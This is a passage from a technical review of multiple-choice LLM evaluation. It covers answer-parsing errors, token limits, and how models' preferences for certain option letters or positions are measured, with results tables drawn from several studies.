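| GPQA Diamond | Qwen-3-32B | 54.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
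| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-3-27B | 46.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |

The patterns understated accuracy by 5 to 14 points for Llama and Qwen, which often put the answer in bold, italics or a box, but not at all for Gemma, which kept more closely to the requested format. On MMLU, Gemma scored one point above Qwen with the patterns but five points below it with the human annotator. On MMLU-Pro, the patterns gave the two models the same score, although Qwen was 14 points better. Llama scored below Gemma on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond with the patterns, but above it with the annotator. A hundred questions are too few to rank these models with any confidence, but they are enough to show the effect of the parser, because both methods scored the same responses.

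The judges came within 2 points of the human annotator in every row, sometimes scoring too high and sometimes too low. The patterns were more accurate on Gemma's MMLU-Pro answers, where the judges gave 2 points too many. One judge was a Qwen model, which might have favoured Qwen-3-32B, but the judges as a group scored that model 2 points too high on GPQA Diamond and 1 point too low on MMLU. The human scores depend on one person's reading of each response, so some small gaps may not be the judges' errors.

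A judge model that is shown the correct answer may give credit to a response that mentions the right option without clearly choosing it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having the model only extract the choice, without seeing the correct answer, and then using ordinary code to check whether the choice is correct. The model can still make mistakes, for instance by solving the question itself when the response is unclear.

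In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods, trying patterns first and falling back on an extractor based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared the same systems through programming interfaces and through chat websites, which format text differently. Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interfaces. A parser that often failed on the websites' formatting could have produced such a gap by itself. To prevent this, they stripped the formatting before extraction.

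Their pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. In a check of 1,280 responses, human annotators agreed with its final result 98.7% of the time. But for the multiple-choice benchmarks, they checked only responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or couldn't read. This check can find correct answers that the pipeline missed, but not wrong answers that it marked correct.

### Truncated reasoning

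No parser can recover an answer that the model never got to write. Harnesses limit the number of tokens in a response, and a limit that is ample for a bare letter can cut off a chain of thought long before its conclusion. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with limits from 8 to 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else:

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
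| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

These answers are numbers too, but the same thing happens to a letter at the end of a long response. A limit of 256 tokens gives the most misleading result, because an accuracy of 51.55% looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre model, whereas 0.08% would suggest a fault.

The problem is worse for reasoning models. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning trace used every token in every response, leaving none for an answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the extraction rule found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. A last-letter rule could do the same on a multiple-choice test by recording the last option mentioned before the cutoff.

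A generous token limit doesn't have to make responses much longer. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because most responses had already finished within the lower limit. Only seven of the 1,319 answers changed, none from wrong to right. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample until hardly any responses are cut off and accuracy stops rising, then reporting the limit and the share of responses that reached it. The right limit for one model may be far too low for another, particularly if only the second writes out its reasoning.

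Some responses are cut off because the model keeps repeating itself and never reaches an answer. A higher length limit wouldn't help, and a user would get no answer either, so it is reasonable to count these responses as wrong, as long as the limit is no tighter than in normal use.

### Should a badly formatted answer count as wrong?

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may mix regional knowledge with the ability to follow detailed instructions. They defend this by arguing that a useful modern model must at least be able to follow instructions. Their view has practical support, because many programs pass a model's output straight to other software, where an answer in the wrong format may be useless even if a person could easily understand it.

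*EuroLLM-22B* takes the opposite position. It argues that formatting should be measured by tests designed for it, such as IFEval, which measures how well models follow explicit instructions, and that bold or italic type shouldn't affect a knowledge score. Counting formatting in both kinds of test penalizes a model twice for the same weakness.

In the report's own results on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.8%, Qwen-3-32B 81.9% and Gemma-3-27B 80.7%. Gemma scored slightly lower than the other two, yet it was the only one that lost nothing to the patterns on the lettered questions. The other two therefore lost points because their answers didn't match this particular set of patterns, not because they were worse at following instructions in general. Different patterns might have penalized different models.

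For a test of knowledge, the lenient reading gives the better main score, provided that someone has checked a sample of the readings by hand. The strict score is still worth publishing beside it, and Romanou and colleagues' two rules make it possible to report both. If a model gets 60% under the strict rule and 75% under the lenient one, a developer whose software needs the exact format knows that 15 points depend on formatting, and that a better prompt or a more lenient parser might recover them. A developer who saw only the 60% would probably think the model didn't know those answers.

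## How is a preference for certain letters or positions measured, and what causes it?

One of the easier ARC questions asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The correct answer is heat, and the other options are light, solar and electrical. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, on this question in all four cyclic orderings, which rotate the list so that each option appears once at every position. The paper uses letter scoring, so no parser can misread the answers.

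| A | B | C | D | Model's letter | Option chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat | Right |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical | Wrong |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar | Wrong |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light | Wrong |

An ordinary evaluation runs only the first ordering and records a correct answer. But Phi-3-mini chose A in every rotation, so it was wrong in the other three. The content of the options still had some influence. When "heat" was at B, C and D, it received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the letters' combined probability, and A received almost all the rest.

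### Flip rate, RStd and placement range

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes across orderings. It can be computed without an answer key. The radiator question counts as a flip because the model chose the same letter each time, which meant four different contents. If it had chosen "light" in every ordering, the question would have counted as stable even though the answer was wrong every time. A low flip rate therefore doesn't mean that a model is accurate.

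The flip rate also doesn't show which letters a model favours. Counting how often the model picks each letter can mislead, because benchmarks don't spread their correct answers evenly. In the MMLU social science questions used in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), D is correct 31.1% of the time and A only 21.7%, so a model that answered every question correctly would look biased towards D.

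*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares how often six chat models chose each letter on ARC-Challenge with how often that letter was correct. GPT-3.5 chose A 18.5% of the time, which is 6.5 points below an even share of 25% but only 4.1 points below A's share of the correct answers. Some preferences are large enough to be clear without this comparison. The 7B chat version of Llama 2 chose A on 57.4% of the questions and never chose D.

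Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing accuracies instead of counts. They group the questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculate the accuracy in each group and take the standard deviation of these accuracies. They call this RStd, where R stands for recall, the usual name for this kind of accuracy. A model that always chose A would have accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and an RStd of 43.3 percentage points. A perfect model would have an RStd of 0, even if the correct answers were unevenly spread across the letters.

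RStd assumes that the groups are equally difficult. If the questions with D as the correct answer were harder, accuracy on them would be lower even for a model with no preference. Zheng and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options and saw no consistent change in RStd. The placement range avoids the assumption because it uses the same questions for every letter. The evaluator moves every correct answer to A and measures accuracy, repeats this for each other letter, and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. The disadvantage is that each letter requires a separate run.

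### Moving every correct answer to one letter

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term selection bias, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, using letter scoring for the open models and the first generated token for GPT-3.5. On MMLU, without worked examples, moving the correct answers had these effects:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Placement range |
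|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 27.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 21.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 19.6 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 13.3 |

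LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points in the original order but beat it by almost 3 when all the correct answers were at A. Its placement range of 27 points means it changed its answer on at least 27% of the questions, because a question with the same result in both arrangements doesn't add to the gap.

The ordinary score does not show this bias because gains at one letter offset losses at another. LLaMA-30B's four accuracies average 53.4%, almost exactly its original score. Their standard deviation is 9.7 points, close to the RStd of 8.5 that Zheng and colleagues calculated from the original order alone. So for this model, a single run was enough to estimate the size of the bias.

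The favoured letter varied from model to model. Falcon-40B scored highest when the correct answers were at C, but its instruction-tuned version scored highest when they were at D. Each model's preference was moderately similar across subjects. LLaMA-30B favoured A and B on all three benchmarks, while GPT-3.5 favoured B and C.

### The best and worst order for each question

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger gaps in the same year. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions without worked examples:

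| Questions | GPT-4: lowest to highest | Gap | InstructGPT: lowest to highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 84.2% to 97.3% | 13.1 | 24.6% to 98.7% | 74.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.7% to 94.6% | 22.9 | 48.3% to 91.4% | 43.1 |
| Professional law (MMLU) | 53.4% to 78.2% | 24.8 | 23.7% to 74.3% | 50.6 |
| High school chemistry (MMLU) | 48.3% to 90.1% | 41.8 | 16.3% to 82.8% | 66.5 |
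| Abstract algebra (MMLU) | 27.0% to 80.0% | 53.0 | 2.0% to 72.0% | 70.0 |

They chose the orderings knowing the correct answers. In effect, the highest accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one order, and the lowest is the share it answers correctly in every order. The gap is therefore the share of questions it gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A model that always answered A would have a gap of 100 points.

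These figures don't estimate how far a published score might be off, because an evaluator who shuffles options without looking at the key will never happen to pick the best order for every question. They are closer to a flip rate than to a placement range. On abstract algebra, for example, InstructGPT's ordinary score was 33%, but only 2% of its answers stayed correct under every order.

### The spread of letter choices as a product

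A model can change its answers often without favouring any letter, or change them rarely but nearly always to the same letter. Ok and colleagues show exactly how the frequency of changes and the preference for a letter combine. They give the model every question in all $K$ rotations of its $K$ options and examine the distribution of all the answers. Let $F$ be the flip rate.

If the model sticks to one option content on a question, that content stands at each letter exactly once, so the question adds equally to every letter. Such stable questions make up a share $1-F$ of the test. For the flipping questions, let $g(r)$ be the share of their answers that fall on letter $r$. The share of all answers on that letter is then

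$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

Subtracting the even share $1/K$ from both sides leaves

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Every letter's deviation from an even share is thus $F$ times the deviation among the flipping answers. The same must hold for the standard deviation across letters:

$$\text{SD}(f) = F \cdot \text{SD}(g).$$

The spread of letter choices equals the flip rate multiplied by how unevenly the flipping answers are distributed across letters. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model and requires no answer key.

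Suppose that 30% of a model's questions flip, and that the answers to these questions fall 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on A to D. The deviations from 25% are 15, 5, −5 and −15 points, so

$$\text{SD}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{0.15^2+0.05^2+0.05^2+0.15^2}{4}} = 0.112,$$

and the spread is $0.30 \times 0.112 = 0.034$. Another model flips on only 10% of the questions, but about 83% of those answers fall on A.

| | Frequent flips, mild preference | Rare flips, strong preference |
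|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 30% | 10% |
| Flipping answers on A, B, C, D | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 83.1%, 5.6%, 5.6%, 5.6% |
| Unevenness of the flipping answers | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 29.5%, 26.5%, 23.5%, 20.5% | 30.8%, 23.1%, 23.1%, 23.1% |
| Spread of letter choices | 0.034 | 0.034 |

If a report gave only the spread, these models would look equally biased, although one changes its answers on three times as many questions. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found a real pair like this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a reasoning test, had nearly the same spread but opposite combinations of the two factors.

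RStd and the placement range can be split in a similar way. Let $S$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and let $h_j$ be its accuracy on the flipping questions when their correct answers stand at letter $j$. Accuracy with every correct answer at $j$ is then

$$A_j = S + F\,h_j.$$

Under balanced orderings, RStd is the standard deviation of these accuracies and equals $F \cdot \text{SD}(h)$. The placement range equals $F$ times the gap between the highest and lowest $h_j$. RStd calculated from a benchmark's original order does not factor this way, because each correct answer appears at only one letter.

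An uneven spread of letters doesn't always make accuracy vary with the position of the correct option. Suppose that, over the four rotations of the radiator options, a model chooses heat, light, heat and light, which fall on A, C, C and A. Since heat is correct, the model is right when heat is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If the correct answer were "solar" instead, the same four choices would be wrong in every rotation, so this question would add nothing to the placement range. In practice, unevenness in the letters and unevenness in the accuracies usually rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across models and benchmarks.

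The identity requires a set of orderings in which every option appears under each letter equally often. With random sets of four orderings, the product typically missed the actual spread by about a sixth. Testing only rotations also finds fewer flips. Where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orderings of four options, the average flip rate was 47.2%, compared with 37.7% for the four rotations alone. The two rates ranked the models almost identically, but one model's rate over four orderings isn't comparable with another's over 24. For a closed model, the evaluator should also send the same ordering twice, because some answers change even when the order stays the same.

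### When the preference is for the content

A preference for an option's content can look like a preference for a letter, especially with "all of the above", which test writers usually put last, at D on a four-option test.

A model can have a substantial RStd even if it has no preference for any letter. Suppose a test has 800 ordinary questions, with correct answers split evenly among A, B, C and D, and a model gets 70% of them right at every letter. Another 100 questions have "all of the above" at D, and the model always chooses it. That option is correct for 70 of these questions, and the other 30 correct answers are split evenly among A, B and C. The model is then right on 210 of the 270 questions whose answer is D, or 77.8%, but on only 140 of the 210 for each other letter, or 66.7%. Its RStd is 4.8 points, close to GPT-3.5's 5.5 on MMLU.

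Reordering the options doesn't solve this. If "all of the above" moves to the top of the list, it has nothing above it, so even an unbiased model may change its answer and add to the flip rate. An option such as "A and B" is worse, because after a shuffle it refers to different contents and the answer key may no longer be right. Zheng and colleagues left out all 450 questions with options like these, or 3.2% of MMLU's test set. Such questions would produce less false signal on MMLU than in the invented test, where they make up 11% of the questions.

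A preference for well-known content, like the bias towards famous names that Abdallah and colleagues found, is easier to distinguish from a preference for letters or positions. If a model picks the most famous name wherever it appears, its answer stays the same when the options are reordered, and its picks are spread equally across the letters. A wrong answer of this kind is an ordinary mistake, not selection bias. Fame could still contribute to selection bias indirectly, by making a wrong option about as attractive as the right one, so that a slight preference for a letter may be enough to decide between them.

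### Labels or positions?

In a normal prompt, B is always the second option, so a preference for B could be token bias, which concerns the label, or position bias, which concerns the place in the list. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them with two changes to the prompt. First they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any label could then stand at any position, and a remaining preference for certain labels would be token bias. They also removed the labels and made the model choose an option by its text, which leaves only position bias. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

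| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changed the bias, but removing them nearly eliminated it. Removing the labels lowered RStd on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across all 20 models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that token bias is a main cause, while position bias is irregular and depends on the model and the task.

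Some of their models don't fit this pattern well. Without labels, LLaMA-30B's RStd on MMLU fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Falcon-40B's from 6.7 to 6.1. Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6. The labels and positions may have favoured different options in that model, so that the two biases partly cancelled out in the standard prompt.

Removing the labels also changes how answers are scored. Zheng and colleagues had to compare the open models' length-adjusted probabilities for whole options, and GPT-3.5 had to write out its choice in full. Some of the drop in RStd could therefore come from the change in scoring.

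Wei and colleagues kept the labels in every prompt and reversed either the labels or the order. For the radiator question, their prompts would look like this:

| Version | Options as listed |
|---|---|
| Original | A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical |
| Labels reversed | D. heat, C. light, B. solar, A. electrical |
| Order reversed | D. electrical, C. solar, B. light, A. heat |
| Contents reversed, as in an ordinary shuffle | A. electrical, B. solar, C. light, D. heat |

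Reversing the labels keeps each content at its position but gives it a new letter. Reversing the order keeps content and letter together but moves them. Wei and colleagues measured how often each change led to a different answer. The rates on MMLU were:

| Model | Labels reversed | Order reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
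| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% |

For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, option order mattered more than the labels in 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks. The Llama 2 chat models showed no consistent pattern. The GPT-3.5 result seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found almost no position bias in that model.

However, the two teams measured different things. RStd rises only if a model's errors favour the same letters or positions on many questions, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whatever its direction. If GPT-3.5 leans towards the first option on some questions and the last on others, reversing the order will change many answers, but these opposite leanings will largely cancel out in RStd. That would fit Zheng and colleagues' description of position bias as irregular. The teams also used different versions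 of GPT-3.5, and a list that runs from D to A is unusual enough that it could itself affect the answers.

The rotations used by Ok and colleagues can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because the letter A is always at the top of the list.

### Uncertainty between the two leading options

Neither kind of bias explains why reordering the options changes some answers and not others. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and that position then determines which one it picks, in a direction that depends on the question.

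For example, suppose that, apart from any letter preference, a model considers heat twice as likely as light, and that it triples the probability of whichever option is at A. Heat leads by six to one when it is at A, but light leads by three to two when the options are swapped, so the answer changes. If the model considered heat ten times as likely, the same preference for A would never change the answer.

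Pezeshkpour and Hruschka could not see the probabilities of GPT-4 or InstructGPT, so their evidence is indirect. The gap between the best and worst orders was larger on tests where the models made more errors. More than 60% of the questions that were sensitive to order for GPT-4 were also sensitive for InstructGPT, often because two options meant nearly the same thing. In one question about what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, "overpriced" competes with "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This evidence would be stronger with a matching figure for the questions whose answers never changed.

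Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models to rank the options and then removed all but the top two, keeping these in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA hardly changed, from 84.3% to 84.2%, which suggests that the discarded options had little effect on its answers. The position of the top two mattered more. Putting them first and last in the list made the bias stronger, and putting them next to each other made it weaker.

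Ok and colleagues tested the idea on open models. They measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely letters in the original order, then checked which questions flipped when the options were rotated. For a typical model and benchmark, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a stable one about 85% of the time (a median AUC of 0.85). Among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the gap also helped distinguish those where it switched between wrong options from those where it kept the same one (an AUC of 0.76), so the pattern isn't merely due to models being less certain and less accurate on hard questions.

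Accurate models also flip less. Across models and benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. Part of this is unavoidable, because every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations. If $A$ is the average accuracy over the rotations, then

$$F \le K(1-A).$$

A model with 90% accuracy on a four-option test can therefore change its answer on at most 40% of the questions. But the limit has no effect at accuracies of 75% or less, and the correlation on four-option tests was still −0.88. Wei and colleagues saw the same tendency across MMLU's 57 subjects. The stronger models changed more answers in subjects where they scored lower. The tendency was less clear in the two smaller Llama 2 models, which scored poorly in almost every subject.

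Uncertainty can be used to predict which questions will flip, and a general letter preference to predict which letters the answers will move to. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference from 5% of the questions by averaging each letter's log-probability over all rotations. Each option's content appears under every letter, so the effect of content roughly cancels out and the letter preference remains. They compared this estimate with the flipping answers on the other 95% using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. On four-option tests, the median similarity was 0.87, and it dropped to −0.10 when they assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters. Models with a stronger overall preference also had flipping answers that were spread less evenly across the letters.

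### Worked examples and training data

Worked examples usually reduce selection bias but don't remove it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MMLU, adding five examples lowered RStd for 17 of the 20 models. LLaMA-65B's fell from 8.3 to 1.8 and GPT-3.5's from 5.5 to 3.8, but Falcon-40B's rose from 6.7 to 8.4. The examples can also change which letter a model prefers. LLaMA-30B, for instance, tended to avoid C until the examples were added, and then favoured it.

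Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose examples that closely resembled each test question and still found large gaps between the best and worst option orders. The gaps tended to shrink when accuracy improved, but adding more examples did not reliably shrink them further. This fits the uncertainty explanation, since examples that don't make the model more certain of its answer leave options that were nearly tied still nearly tied. Examples can also introduce bias, as Wang and colleagues' dummy example ending in "Answer: C" did.

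Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which letters models favour, either within the LLaMA family or within Llama 2. This is evidence against the idea that token bias arises because some letters are more often correct in the training text, since models trained on the same text should then favour the same letters. They suspect that the content and order of the training data interact with model size and training settings, but they didn't train any models to test this.

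### Evidence from inside the model

Attention heads in a language model carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, gets from the correct option to its letter. It found a small number of these heads that attend to the correct option's label and make that letter more probable. They appeared to identify the label partly by its position in the list, such as second. This explanation worked well for the usual labels but only partly for random letters.

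If the same heads use both the label and its place in the list, token bias and position bias may not be cleanly separable inside the model. Changing the labels would then also disrupt how the model finds a position. This could be one reason the experiments on labels and order disagree, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test it.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, which used the question about the colour of corn, found that attention in a few middle layers largely determines which letter the model will choose. Later layers then make that letter more probable, mostly through a few attention heads. Models also differed in how they adjusted to unusual labels. Both studies mainly examined how models produce correct letters, so they show where a bias could arise, but not why a particular model prefers A. Ok and colleagues relied only on output probabilities, and they leave open whether uncertainty inside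 the model causes the flips.

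## Do large and reasoning models still change answers when options are reordered?

Most of the evidence on selection bias comes from older, less capable models that had to answer immediately. Larger models and models that reason before answering make fewer mistakes, but they may still favor one answer position on questions they find hard.

### Moving the correct answers in larger models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the placement range of eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They moved the correct answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions from letter to letter, with the letters in their usual order. They set the temperature to 0 and ran the models without their thinking modes. Two of their four prompts asked for the letter directly, and two asked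 for a chain of thought first. These are the placement ranges in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
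| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.2's 3.6 points are well below the 13.3 that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model does have the largest range when it answers directly, but among the other models, size doesn't predict the range well. Qwen3-235B's range is nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4's is five times that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has less than half as many weights.

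The prompt had a clearer effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt that had no examples reduced the range for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's. With that addition, no model had a range much above 5 points.

Worked examples had less predictable effects. Qwen3-1.7B, given five examples and answering directly, lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answers moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct letters may be unevenly distributed in the existing collection they took the examples from, but they don't report a run with a different set. They call the examples' effect on the largest models marginal. That fits the results for direct answers, but not those for chain-of-thought examples, where GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 8.1 points, the largest range in that column.

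### Other languages

For Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, Li and colleagues used 25 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 1,425 per language, and the chain-of-thought prompt without examples. The placement ranges of the five largest models other than Qwen3-30B were:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
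| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Some of this spread would appear even without bias, because four runs rarely give identical scores. Suppose a model is undecided on 10% of the questions and has a 50% chance of getting each of those right in every run, wherever the correct option is placed. Its four scores would typically span about 0.9 points on 1,425 questions and about 0.3 points on the full English test. DeepSeek-V4's spread of 1.6 points in Spanish is not far above 0.9. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between models in this table mean little.

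Chance can't explain GPT-5.2's 20.8-point range in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5-point range in Arabic, but oddly, each model has such a large range in only one language. The cause could be a real preference that appears only in that language, or a fault in how the software read the answers. For example, a parser that fell back on the first option letter in a response would give extra credit when the correct option was at A. Li and colleagues don't explain either figure, and someone would have to read a sample of the responses to find the cause.

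### Are reasoning models nearly immune?

Li and colleagues' strongest claim is that models with extended reasoning are "nearly immune to position bias". They tested this on multiple-choice questions with only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they show the results in a graph without giving the ranges. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had little bias left to remove, because its accuracy was already nearly uniform without its thinking mode. Its accuracy was lower with thinking on, which they attribute to overthinking on simple questions. The claim therefore depends mainly on an improvement in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose range in English was only 3.4 points to begin with. The same two models also became less sensitive to position when finding an answer in one of 20 documents, but that task differs from choosing between listed options.

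An earlier experiment covered far more reasoning models and found larger effects. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested 20 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on GPQA Diamond. They first put every correct answer at A, then moved them all to B, C and D in turn. In a separate test, they kept the correct option at the top of the list but gave it a different letter. For the radiator question, the list might be "B. heat, A. light, C. solar, D. electrical".

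The table gives the average shift in accuracy from the starting arrangement, in percentage points, with the smallest and largest shifts in brackets:

| Model size | Number of models | Correct answer moved | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 | 8.3 (2.6 to 12.4) | 9.2 (5.0 to 16.0) |
| 7 billion | 3 | 4.8 (2.6 to 6.3) | 12.5 (10.8 to 14.4) |
| 14 billion | 3 | 2.2 (1.1 to 3.2) | 9.1 (8.4 to 9.5) |
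| 32 billion | 4 | 4.7 (3.4 to 6.1) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.9) |

Zhu and colleagues say that most of the shifts exceeded 5 points, which is true of 19 of the 20 models when the letters changed but only 12 when the correct answer moved. Among the seven models with 14 billion weights or more, moving the answer shifted only two by more than 5 points. Accuracy was highest with the answers at A, so the shifts from moving the answer are close to placement ranges and are the better comparison with Li and colleagues' results. The larger shifts from changing the letters may be partly due to how unusual a list that runs B, A, C, D is. Still, the correct option stayed at the top throughout that test, so its label affected these models' answers even with reasoning.

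GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so scores vary a lot from run to run. Over 64 runs of the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the larger models, scored between 61.1% and 75.8%. An evaluator who ran each arrangement once could easily find a 5-point shift by chance. Zhu and colleagues averaged all 64 runs, and when they repeated the procedure unchanged, no model's GPQA Diamond score moved by more than 0.7 points, so run-to-run noise can't account for shifts of 5 or 10 points. Averaging doesn't make up for the small number of questions, though, and a different set of 198 might be more or less sensitive to order.

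These shifts also matter for published scores, because some open-source evaluation frameworks put the correct answer at A by default. DeepSeek had published GPQA Diamond scores for four of the models, and all four were lower than the scores Zhu and colleagues got with every correct answer at A. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 54.7% with the correct answers at A, compared with a published 49.1%. That 5.6-point gap nearly matches the 5.5-point shift from moving the answers. Other settings may also have differed, but a developer who adopted the default could report a gain of several points without improving the model.

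The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues used smaller models and much harder questions. DeepSeek's own 7B model got only about half of the questions right. For the 7B models, two options were probably often nearly tied, so position could change the answer more easily than it does for a strong model on MMLU. "Nearly immune" may fairly describe DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU, but it is too broad for reasoning models in general.

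### Stable accuracy and changed answers

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from ten past versions of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which has five options per question. All eight models reasoned before answering, and each saw the same shuffle. Six of them are shown here:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Results changed |
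|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

QwQ-32B was equally accurate in both orders, yet 64 of its results changed. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has no preferred position, because after a random shuffle, gains at a favoured letter and losses at the others largely cancel. Ku's finding that no model chose any letter significantly more often than expected from an even spread is better evidence.

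The placement range reveals such a preference, but it can miss flips just as easily because it also depends on how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies from letter to letter. If a model changes its answer on 20% of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions ranges from 48% to 52% across letters, the placement range is 0.8 points. So DeepSeek-V4's 1.5-point range in English means that it changed its answer on at least 1.5% of the questions, but the share could be much higher.

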